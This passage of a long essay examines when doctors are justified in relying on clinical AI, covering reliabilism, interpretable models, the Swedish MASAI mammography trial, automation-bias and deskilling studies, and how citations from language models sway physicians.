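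Whether the doctor is justified in believing the output depends on how we describe the process she is using. She is justified if the process is "using this system", which is right 95% of the time, but probably not if it is "using this system on patients like this one", which is right 60% of the time. Philosophers call this the generality problem. In their standard example, Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and believes he sees a maple tree. His process could be described as perception, as vision, or as vision of a maple in good light. Each description has its own success rate, and reliabilism alone does not determine which one to use.

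One proposed answer is to describe the process as ordinary people would. The doctor would say she knew because "the system flagged it", and that description gives an accuracy of 95%. The philosopher Jack Lyons prefers a finer description that includes every condition affecting the accuracy of the process, such as the lighting in Smith's case. That description gives 60%. Lyons's answer is plainly better for a medical decision, because a doctor who knows that her patient belongs to the difficult group and still relies on the 95% figure is making a mistake.

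But the finer description rests on only 50 cases, so the 60% is a rough estimate. If the doctor narrows the group further, to patients of the same age with the same kidney function, she may have only five cases, which is hardly any evidence. At the extreme, the group contains only her patient, and the system's reliability is either 100% or 0%, depending on whether it is right.

A sensible rule is to use the narrowest group that has enough data. But any patient belongs to many groups, and someone has to judge which differences are likely to affect the output. That takes some understanding of how the system can fail. The second premise is therefore too strong, because people can establish reliability without following the computation only if they have some idea of what might make it go wrong.

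A system's accuracy can also differ by the kind of output it gives. Epic's first sepsis model was right about most hospital stays at Michigan, but most of its alerts were wrong. Gitau describes a subtler case, in which a system might recognise typical plasma cells well but fail on the abnormal forms most common in aggressive disease, where the classification matters most for treatment.

The doctor in the thought experiment may have no way of knowing that her patient belongs to the difficult group. If so, she is not to blame for relying on the 95% figure, but the patient still gets an answer from a process that is right 60% of the time. Goldman's example of Geraldine, who sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots, illustrates the same problem. Her friend Henry can see that her technique is reliable without being able to describe it, which supports the second premise. But he has only watched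 her shoot from her usual spots, so his evidence is much weaker if she moves to the halfway line.

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, raise a related objection to computational reliabilism. If a generally reliable system tells a patient with cancer that he is healthy, it is still reliable by the theory's standard, since one error hardly changes the average. Durán and Pozzi ask whether doctors may go on relying on it as before. That depends mainly on what caused the error. If it was chance, the error gives no new reason to doubt the system's track record. But the error could also be the first sign of a group of patients for whom the system often fails, and the hospital will not find out which it is unless somebody investigates.

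### From an average to a decision

Output that is right 60% of the time can be useful. It is worth having if the doctor alone would be right in 55% of such cases, but it should carry little weight if she would be right in 80%. She seldom knows her own accuracy, which suggests that hospitals should measure how well doctors do with and without the system, as well as how well the system does alone.

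Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, revise computational reliabilism by assessing the doctor and the system together as one process. They ask when a patient or a regulator may believe the joint result. One piece of evidence is complementarity, meaning that the pair makes smaller errors than either alone. They cite a review of more than 100 studies which found that people with AI often outperformed people without it, but that complementarity did not appear on average, and that the effect was negative for prediction tasks. As with any track record, researchers can calculate complementarity only after learning the right answers, and a good average can hide a group for which the pair does badly.

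A system's track record gives the doctor at most a reason to trust its output, and other evidence may outweigh that reason. In a standard philosophical example, Alice sees a vase that looks red, and a friend tells her that it is a white vase under red light. Her eyesight is as reliable as before, but she should no longer be sure of the colour. Similarly, a doctor whose examination of the patient contradicts the output can't settle the matter by citing the system's record. She needs to know how often the system is right when its output conflicts with the examination, and few hospitals will have that figure.

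Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability can justify believing an algorithm's output but never, on its own, acting on it. They give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, because waiting could be fatal. Others would wait for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups can accept the prediction, and both are putting safety first. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) challenge Durán and Jongsma on this point in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They discuss the gap between justifying a belief and justifying an action, and find some of the arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

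### When conditions change

A track record describes past cases, but a doctor has to form a belief about a current patient. Durán therefore treats reliability as a propensity, meaning what a system would usually do across a suitable range of cases, rather than a tally of past results. (*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes the framework as frequentist, and Durán and Formanek's original version allows either reading.) A propensity is closer to what a doctor wants to know, but nobody can observe one directly, so the evidence for it still consists largely of past results.

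Those results can go out of date. Weather forecasts are more accurate than they were twenty years ago, so the reliability of believing a forecast depends on which years one counts. A clinical model can also become less accurate over time. If nobody notices, the doctor goes on believing its outputs because of past results that no longer reflect its accuracy.

Moving a system to a new hospital has a similar effect. Durán suggests that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, ran into difficulties in South Korea and Denmark because it was reliable only locally. Only a fraction of its recommendations there matched those of local doctors. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because doctors in different countries may follow different guidelines, and a mismatch doesn't establish who was right. Still, it shows that a hospital elsewhere could not simply rely on the system's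 track record in New York.

### Who can see the record

Doctors and nurses usually know a system's record only from what others tell them. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues that if someone passes on a claim without good enough grounds, a listener who accepts it isn't justified either, however carefully she listened. By this standard, a doctor who relies on a brochure has no better grounds for trusting the system than the study behind the brochure provides. The same applies to a doctor who relies on Epic's own figures for its sepsis model.

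Durán and Pozzi acknowledge a version of this problem, which they call the "tyranny of the few". Nobody ever has all the relevant indicators, so the few that are available have too much influence. They treat it as a limit on human knowledge, but commercial interests probably make it worse, since a company has an incentive to publish its best figures first.

The system's own outputs cannot supply the missing evidence of its reliability. In another philosophical example, Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and counts the reading as correct. After many such readings, she decides that the gauge is always accurate, though she has never checked the tank. A hospital makes a milder form of this mistake if it counts an alert as correct because the alert prompted a doctor to record the diagnosis.

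In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) say that doctors should understand the input data and its quality, judge whether an output is reasonable, and notice when their own skills are declining, but do not need to become programmers. This is a fair minimum, but it would catch only some errors. An oncologist would probably notice a dose ten times too high, but might well miss one that was 20% too high for a patient with weak kidneys. To guard against that, she needs the sort of information Ferrario and colleagues include among their indicators, such as results for separate groups of patients, warnings about when not to use the system, and notice of any update.

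### Interpretable models and added explanations

In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions if they can build an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow. She therefore rejects the choice between trusting a black box blindly and looking inside it. An interpretable model also differs from a black box with an explanation added afterwards. LIME, a common tool for adding explanations, fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around a single case. If the black box diagnoses flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Rudin objects that such an explanation cannot be fully faithful, because if it were, it would amount to the original model and nobody would need the black box. If explanations are right 90%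 of the time, the user cannot tell which 10% are wrong.

Rudin also disputes the assumption that simple models are less accurate. In one of her examples, a short list of rules using only age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts. Anyone can check whether such rules were applied correctly.

The best-known medical example supporting her position concerns pneumonia. Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 how researchers had trained several models to predict which patients would die, and a rule-based model learned that asthma lowered the risk. This was true in the data because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A model that had learned this pattern could score well on past records, yet it would endanger lives if doctors used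 it to decide who could safely go home. The researchers found the problem because they could read the rules, and they worried that a neural network trained on the same data had learned the same pattern without anyone being able to see it. Testing the model on patients might also have exposed the error, but only after putting them at risk.

Durán and Jongsma's main argument against transparency does not resolve this. They point out that a second algorithm which explains the first may itself be opaque or biased, so someone has to justify believing its explanation, perhaps with a third algorithm, and so on. This regress is a real difficulty for tools like LIME, but not for Rudin's models, in which the rules a person reads are the ones that produce the output. Durán and Jongsma also soften their position by adding transparency to the list of reliability indicators and, at one point, calling it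 necessary.

*Black-box AI in Medicine*, an Oxford thesis by Mishra, gives a better reply. How well a simple model works depends largely on how well people already understand what is being modelled. Deep learning performs well on medical images partly because it combines far more features than anyone could track, and Mishra thinks models simple enough to interpret are unlikely to keep up. If an opaque system finds more cancers than the best interpretable one, more patients will die if hospitals insist on the interpretable one. Such a gap exists for some tasks and not others, so a hospital should ask to see the comparison. Simple models can also perform badly, as Epic's first sepsis model did. It was a logistic regression, which Mishra counts as interpretable, though anyone who read its list of inputs could at least have asked why it included doctors' orders.

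In a 2021 article, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam shared Rudin's doubts about added explanations but, unlike her, said hospitals should depend on thorough validation instead. They concluded that current methods cannot reliably explain individual decisions. For example, a heat map can show which part of a chest X-ray most influenced a diagnosis of pneumonia, but not what in that area mattered, and a doctor is likely to assume it was whatever she would have looked for herself. Such methods may still help developers find faults across many cases. Finding out how explanations affect doctors' decisions requires experiments.

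### Reliance without trust

Joshua Hatherley accepts that doctors can rely on AI but denies that they can trust it. He argues that relying on someone means predicting how they will behave, while trusting them means judging how they ought to behave. Because software has no obligations, he considers "trustworthy AI" a conceptual mistake. He also warns that if patients have to depend on systems that cannot be trusted, there may be less trust in clinical relationships.

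Durán and Pozzi describe three ways of resisting this conclusion. The first defines trust more thinly, as relying on a system without monitoring it. Critics reply that this is only reliance, since it cannot explain why people feel betrayed when trust is broken. Unmonitored reliance is also a poor ideal for software whose accuracy can fall unnoticed. The second view is that doctors trust a system when they give it authority over a question, while its designers bear the resulting obligations. The third is that doctors trust the people who designed and developed the system, not the machine itself.

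The outcome of this dispute has little effect on whether to believe an output, because the evidence of reliability is the same under any definition. It matters when that evidence turns out to be bad. A doctor whose dosing system fails may be disappointed in the software, but if its maker knew that it failed for patients with weak kidneys and left those patients out of the published figures, the maker has betrayed her.

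## Breast cancer screening with AI, and what happens when its suggestion is wrong

Breast screening is one of the few medical tasks for which a large randomised trial has compared doctors with and without AI. Screening programmes invite women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, about every two years. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each scan and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. They can take difficult cases to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis which found that double reading catches 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for roughly 2,300 second readings. Many countries are short of radiologists.

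### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could pick out the scans that need a second reader. The software, Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, scored each scan in the AI group from 1 to 10 on a scale designed to put about a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists knew the score from the start but had to examine the images before turning on the marks. For roughly the top 1% of scans, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

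In the comparison group, two radiologists read each scan without AI, and the second could see the first one's opinion, as is usual in that part of Sweden. The same 16 radiologists read scans from both groups. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read.

The trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The table's screening results come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and its two-year results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The counts of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

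| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

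With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the number of false alarms barely changed. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers never become dangerous.

A test of the software alone could not have predicted this, because comparing its scores on old scans with the women's later diagnoses measures how well it ranks scans, not what radiologists do with the ranking. In the trial, radiologists often overruled the software. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 490 had scans ranked in the top 1%, and 136 of these women turned out to have cancer. Recalling all 490 would have caused up to 354 false alarms. The radiologists recalled 189, which caused 53.

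The software also influenced the radiologists. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, and her colleagues intended to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a scan was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. The trial measured the combined effect of the scores, the marks and the number of readers, so it can't show how much each contributed. Lång says in Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is now running the software on the comparison group's scans to see whether knowing the score changed the radiologists' decisions as expected.

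### Cancers that appear between screenings

A higher detection rate does not prove that screening has improved. The extra cancers might be slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed anyone, and the detection rate does not measure how many cancers radiologists missed. The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result, is a stronger test. These cancers are usually found because a woman notices symptoms, so few are harmless, and they tend to be aggressive. In retrospective studies, 20% to 30% of them had already looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram.

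The trial mainly tested whether the AI group would have at most 20% more interval cancers than the comparison group. It had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The AI method narrowly passed, because 18% is below the 20% limit, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. Lund University's announcement of "fewer missed cancer cases" is literally true, since 82 women in the AI group had interval cancers compared with 93 in the comparison group, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

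The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because finding more harmless tumours would also raise sensitivity. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338 / (338 + 82) for the AI group. With 93 interval cancers, the same number as the other group, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been 78%.

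Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet after two years doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the 65 extra cancers are probably tumours that standard screening would have found in the next round, which is a benefit if earlier treatment works better. Others may be overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. The evidence for overdiagnosis is mixed. Low-grade in situ cancers, the most likely to be overdiagnosed, were equally rare in both groups, but 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade. Lång's team plans to study the next screening round, which should help settle the question.

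The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. It took place in one country, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that this may limit how far the results apply elsewhere. Many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening.

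### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

MASAI tested a good system in ordinary use, where most of its output was right. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined what radiologists do when the output is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan is. Each scan came with a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

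| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a scan was.

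These figures probably exaggerate the danger in a real clinic. The AI was simulated, and 30% of its suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. No patient's care depended on the answers. The researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging, that they did not test the radiologists without AI. If some of the 12 scans were hard to classify, the radiologists would have got some of them wrong anyway, so automation bias, the habit of giving a machine's output too much weight, may not explain the whole fall from 80% to 20%.

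Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham later tested a commercial AI system by asking ten mammogram readers to examine 60 scans, first unaided and then, six weeks later, with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that on the 14 cancers the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. Eye tracking also showed slightly fewer and shorter pauses on these scans.

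False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 normal scans that the software wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. On one of these scans, six of the ten readers saw something suspicious without the software, but only two did when it displayed three marks with scores of 10% to 35%. The low scores may have reassured them. The researchers deliberately chose many scans that the software got wrong, so the experiment can't show how often such errors would occur in a clinic. But it suggests that a missing mark can be more dangerous than a wrong one, because a reader can inspect a marked area and dismiss it, but nothing draws her attention to an unmarked cancer.

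Studies of other kinds of imaging found similar but less alarming effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI raised false alarms, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called normal fell from 63% to 23%, but very experienced readers did not change their ratings. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. AI improved their estimates overall, but wrong advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

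Doctors can be misled by other people's advice too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Double reading carries some of this risk when the second radiologist can see the first one's opinion.

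### Why both results can be true

AI can improve radiologists' average performance and still make them worse on the scans it gets wrong. If *e* is the share of suggestions that are wrong, then

accuracy with AI = (1 − *e*) × accuracy when the suggestion is right + *e* × accuracy when it is wrong

Based on Dratsch's figures, inexperienced radiologists would be 62% accurate if 30% of the AI's suggestions were wrong, and 77% accurate if 5% were. If these radiologists would be right 70% of the time without AI, the system would help them on average as long as fewer than about 16% of its suggestions were wrong, even though it would badly mislead them in those cases. This is only an illustration, because nobody measured their accuracy without AI, and they were choosing a category rather than deciding whether to recall a woman.

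The two studies also gave radiologists different kinds of help. Dratsch's participants saw a proposed conclusion, while the radiologists in MASAI saw a score and, on the more suspicious scans, marks they could check against their own first impression. A second radiologist read the scans with the highest scores, and a consensus meeting was available for the difficult ones. These features may have limited automation bias, but the trial did not test them separately.

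Some women in MASAI could have been worse off with AI even though the average result was good, just as Skitka's flight-simulator students did better overall with an automated aid but worse on the events it missed. Invasive lobular cancers are often hard to see on a mammogram, and radiologists found 31 of them with AI and 40 without it. The difference could be chance, and earlier data do not suggest that the software gives these cancers unusually low scores, but a real disadvantage for a small group would look much like this at first. Lång's team is reviewing the interval cancers to find out which were visible on the earlier scan.

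### Routing scans by score

MASAI used the AI score mainly to decide how much human attention each scan received, which is known as routing. A system that routes cases can decide some of them itself, defer others to a person, and ask for a second reader where one person might not be enough. Lång and colleagues give the results by score for the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

| Score | Scans | Radiologists | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
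|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

A second reading is worthwhile if *p* × *g* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the scan shows cancer, *g* is how much the second reader raises the chance of finding it, *L* is the harm of missing it and *c* is the cost of the reading. If *g* is ten percentage points at every score, radiologists would need about 140 second readings to find one more cancer among scans that score 10, but about 50,000 among those that score 1 to 7.

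The same reasoning raises the question of whether low-scoring scans need a radiologist at all. Lång and colleagues assume a reading rate of 50 scans an hour, at which a radiologist would spend about 100 hours on low-scoring scans for each cancer found. If the software had cleared these scans by itself, it would have saved radiologists about three-quarters of the first readings but missed at least six of the 244 cancers. Whether that is acceptable depends on what radiologists would do with the time. The MASAI team left the final decision with radiologists, partly because the legal position of software that reads scans alone is unclear.

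Other trials have used the score differently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists read scans without seeing the AI result. Scans above a set score went to the consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged them. This keeps the AI from influencing the first opinions, but adding it to two human readers doesn't save reading time. Hernström and colleagues report that two studies, in Sweden and Hungary, combined AI with a single reader and found 4% to 5% more cancers than double reading. MASAI's larger gain may come from showing radiologists the AI's output while they read, although the software also differed.

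A hospital that gives a second reading to the most suspicious tenth of scans only needs the software to rank them correctly. If the hospital lets the software clear scans below a certain risk, the risk estimates must also be well calibrated. Suppose the software puts 50,000 scans at a risk of 1 in 5,000, and the hospital has one radiologist read each scan. If the software is right, the scans contain 10 cancers. If the true risk is 1 in 500, they contain 100, and a radiologist who misses a quarter of cancers will miss 25 instead of two or three.

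A falsely low score can weaken several safeguards at once. It removes the second reader, and in MASAI a score below 8 also meant that no marks appeared. The remaining radiologist also expects to find nothing. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that sorting scans by risk may unconsciously change how readily radiologists flag them. Falsely high scores do less harm to patients, but they send more scans to two readers and use up the time that routing was meant to save.

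In MASAI, about a tenth of scans should have scored 10, but only 7.2% did, so roughly 1,500 fewer women had a second reader than the scale implied. This does not seem to have done any harm, but it is a reason to check a cut-off on local scans before using it. Software updates can also change which scans get a second reader. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer version did so for 93.5%. Both versions gave a score of 10 to only about 45% of the scans that preceded an interval cancer, so under MASAI's rules more than half of those scans would go to a single reader.

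A hospital would need at least two years to learn from its interval cancers that the routing had gone wrong. It could check sooner by tracking the share of detected cancers that the AI had scored 10, which was 85% among the first 40,000 women in MASAI's AI group. A fall in that share would be an early warning, but this check cannot find cancers that the radiologist also missed.

### Detection after doctors get used to AI

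Lång and colleagues warned that good results could lead radiologists to rely on AI too much over time. Radiologists who do so might become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence for this loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that these systems raise the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, by 8.1 percentage points.

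Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The AI was then on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, in about the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance was partly to blame.

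The main objection is that the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, although their final model used only two age groups, under 60 and older. Sánchez adds that the season or other changes over time could explain the result. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, did not fall.

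Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may have become less watchful rather than less skilled. They had almost 28 years of experience on average, and it seems unlikely that they forgot within three months how to recognise an adenoma. If they were only less watchful, reminders or regular practice without AI might be enough to reverse the effect.

A larger study has since found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. Because the study counted polyps of at least 5 mm, its percentages cannot be compared directly with the Polish ones.

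| Examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. This makes a large general loss of skill less likely, but it does not refute the Polish result. The Norwegian study would not have detected a decline in finding the smallest growths. AI also did not help the experienced doctors in that study, so they may never have come to depend on it. Finally, the Norwegian doctors stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors switched between days with and without it, which might make it easier to forget that no marks would appear.

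MASAI's radiologists also switched between reading with AI and reading without it. If using AI had made them worse at reading without it, the comparison group's results would have been worse and the trial would have overstated the benefit of AI. There is little sign of this, since radiologists found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the comparison group, about the same as the screening programme's usual rate when the team planned the trial.

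## Language-model advice that comes with reasons and citations

The software in the Swedish screening trial gave radiologists a score and marked suspicious places on the image. A large language model, an AI system that is trained on text and answers in fluent prose, can give a doctor a diagnosis, an argument for it and a list of sources. The doctor can compare the argument with the patient's chart and read the sources, which should make the advice easier to check. In experiments, however, doctors have also found some wrong answers more convincing when a source seemed to back them up.

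### How a model produces an answer and its reasons

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

If only two tokens were possible, with scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities would be 88% and 12%. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It usually picks with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers.

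These probabilities describe how well a token continues the text. Training makes true statements likelier continuations in many cases, which is why models do well in medical exams, but no step in the calculation compares a statement with the facts. The model produces its reasons in the same way as its diagnosis. Reasons written before the diagnosis can influence it, though they may leave out whatever made the difference, and reasons written afterwards can only support a diagnosis already made. For example, if a referral letter mentions that the family doctor suspects gout, the model might answer "gout" because of that remark but give only the swollen toe and the uric acid as reasons. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a 2023 study that found omissions of this kind. Sensible reasons are therefore weak evidence of how the model reached its answer, though a doctor can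 still check whether they are true and whether they justify the diagnosis.

### How retrieval attaches sources

A model without access to documents writes references from patterns in its training data, and some of those references are false. In preliminary tests for *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), leading models wrote plausible article identifiers that matched no paper or an unrelated one. Retrieval-augmented generation reduces this problem by searching a collection of documents and giving the model relevant passages along with the question.

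Retrieval can also change a model's answer. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about a young woman with a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. Without tools, OpenAI's o3 model recommended adenosine, the standard treatment. With its search tool, it found a guideline warning against adenosine in asthma and correctly recommended verapamil.

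CORA, a system that German researchers built to answer questions about skin disease, attaches sources in four steps:

1. The developers split clinical guidelines and a textbook into short passages and convert each into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. A language model plans the search, and the software fetches the 50 passages whose numbers are most similar to those of the query.
3. The same model judges whether the passages contain enough information. If they don't, it rewrites the query and searches again, up to three rounds in all.
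4. A ranking program keeps the ten best passages, and a second language model answers from them and lists the numbers of those it used.

None of these steps proves that a cited passage supports the answer. Similarity mostly reflects the topic, so a passage can cover the right disease and drugs but not which drug to choose. The citation is also just a number that the model writes. *Med-V1* (2026) found that GPT-5 and GPT-4o made fewer claims supported by their citations than human experts did. Experts make this mistake too, and the study confirmed 32 cases in which clinical guidelines cited an article that did not support the statement.

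### The citation experiment

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how doctors use such sources. The 46 participants were physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after their training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering a question alone, the doctor saw CORA's choice and the passages it cited, marked whether each passage supported that choice, and could then change their answer. The answering model was Llama-4 Scout, which a clinic can run on its own computers. Software highlighted the relevant sentences, and the researchers hid the titles of the sources so that doctors would not trust a passage more because it came from a famous textbook.

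Over 736 decisions, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven of them improved and one got worse. Together, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 decisions, or 87.5%, so the doctors would have scored higher by copying it every time.

To examine reliance, Chanda and colleagues used two measures that count only the decisions in which following CORA could change the result:

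- Relative AI reliance covers decisions in which the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right. It is the share in which she adopted CORA's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers decisions in which the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. It is the share in which she kept her own answer.

Ideally both would be 100%. A doctor who always obeyed CORA would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who ignored it would score the reverse. The actual results were 64.3% and 64.6%, which looks like fairly balanced judgment, but they changed sharply depending on whether the doctor thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

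| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Doctors resisted wrong answers 92.0% of the time when no citation seemed to support them and 34.8% of the time when one did. In 15 of the 23 decisions where a citation seemed to support the wrong answer, a doctor who had been right gave up the correct answer.

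The difference is large, but it is based on 48 decisions, and the researchers did not randomise citation support. The doctors rated the support themselves after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been more willing to mark a passage as supporting it. Doctors may also have been less sure of their first answers on some questions, which would make them more likely both to rate a citation as supportive and to switch. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show how many doctors would have switched to a wrong answer with no source attached. A few answers marked wrong may have had real support, if a current guideline disagreed with an old exam key.

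Sensible use of the citations would also produce some of the fall in resistance. In 144 decisions, a doctor and CORA disagreed, one of them was right, and a citation seemed supportive. The doctors ended up with the right answer in 101 of these, compared with 121 if they had always switched to CORA's answer and 23 if they had never switched. Apparent support was a good reason to switch on average, but doctors could not use it to tell the 23 bad switches from the 121 good ones. These odds also overstate CORA's reliability, because the researchers used only questions for which its search had found enough material, fewer than half of the original pool. A doctor is likely to consult such a system about unusual patients, for whom the guidelines may contain less.

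### Trials of wrong advice

Chanda's team could study only the mistakes that CORA happened to make. Other researchers have inserted mistakes themselves, which lets them assign wrong advice at random. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received versions in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six.

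About 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. That gap is an average that includes three cases in which both groups had the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in each case where they appeared. The course did not protect the doctors, but the trial can't show whether it helped a little because there was no untrained group. There was also no group working without AI, so part of the gap may reflect good advice that the group with flawed advice missed, rather than harm from the errors.

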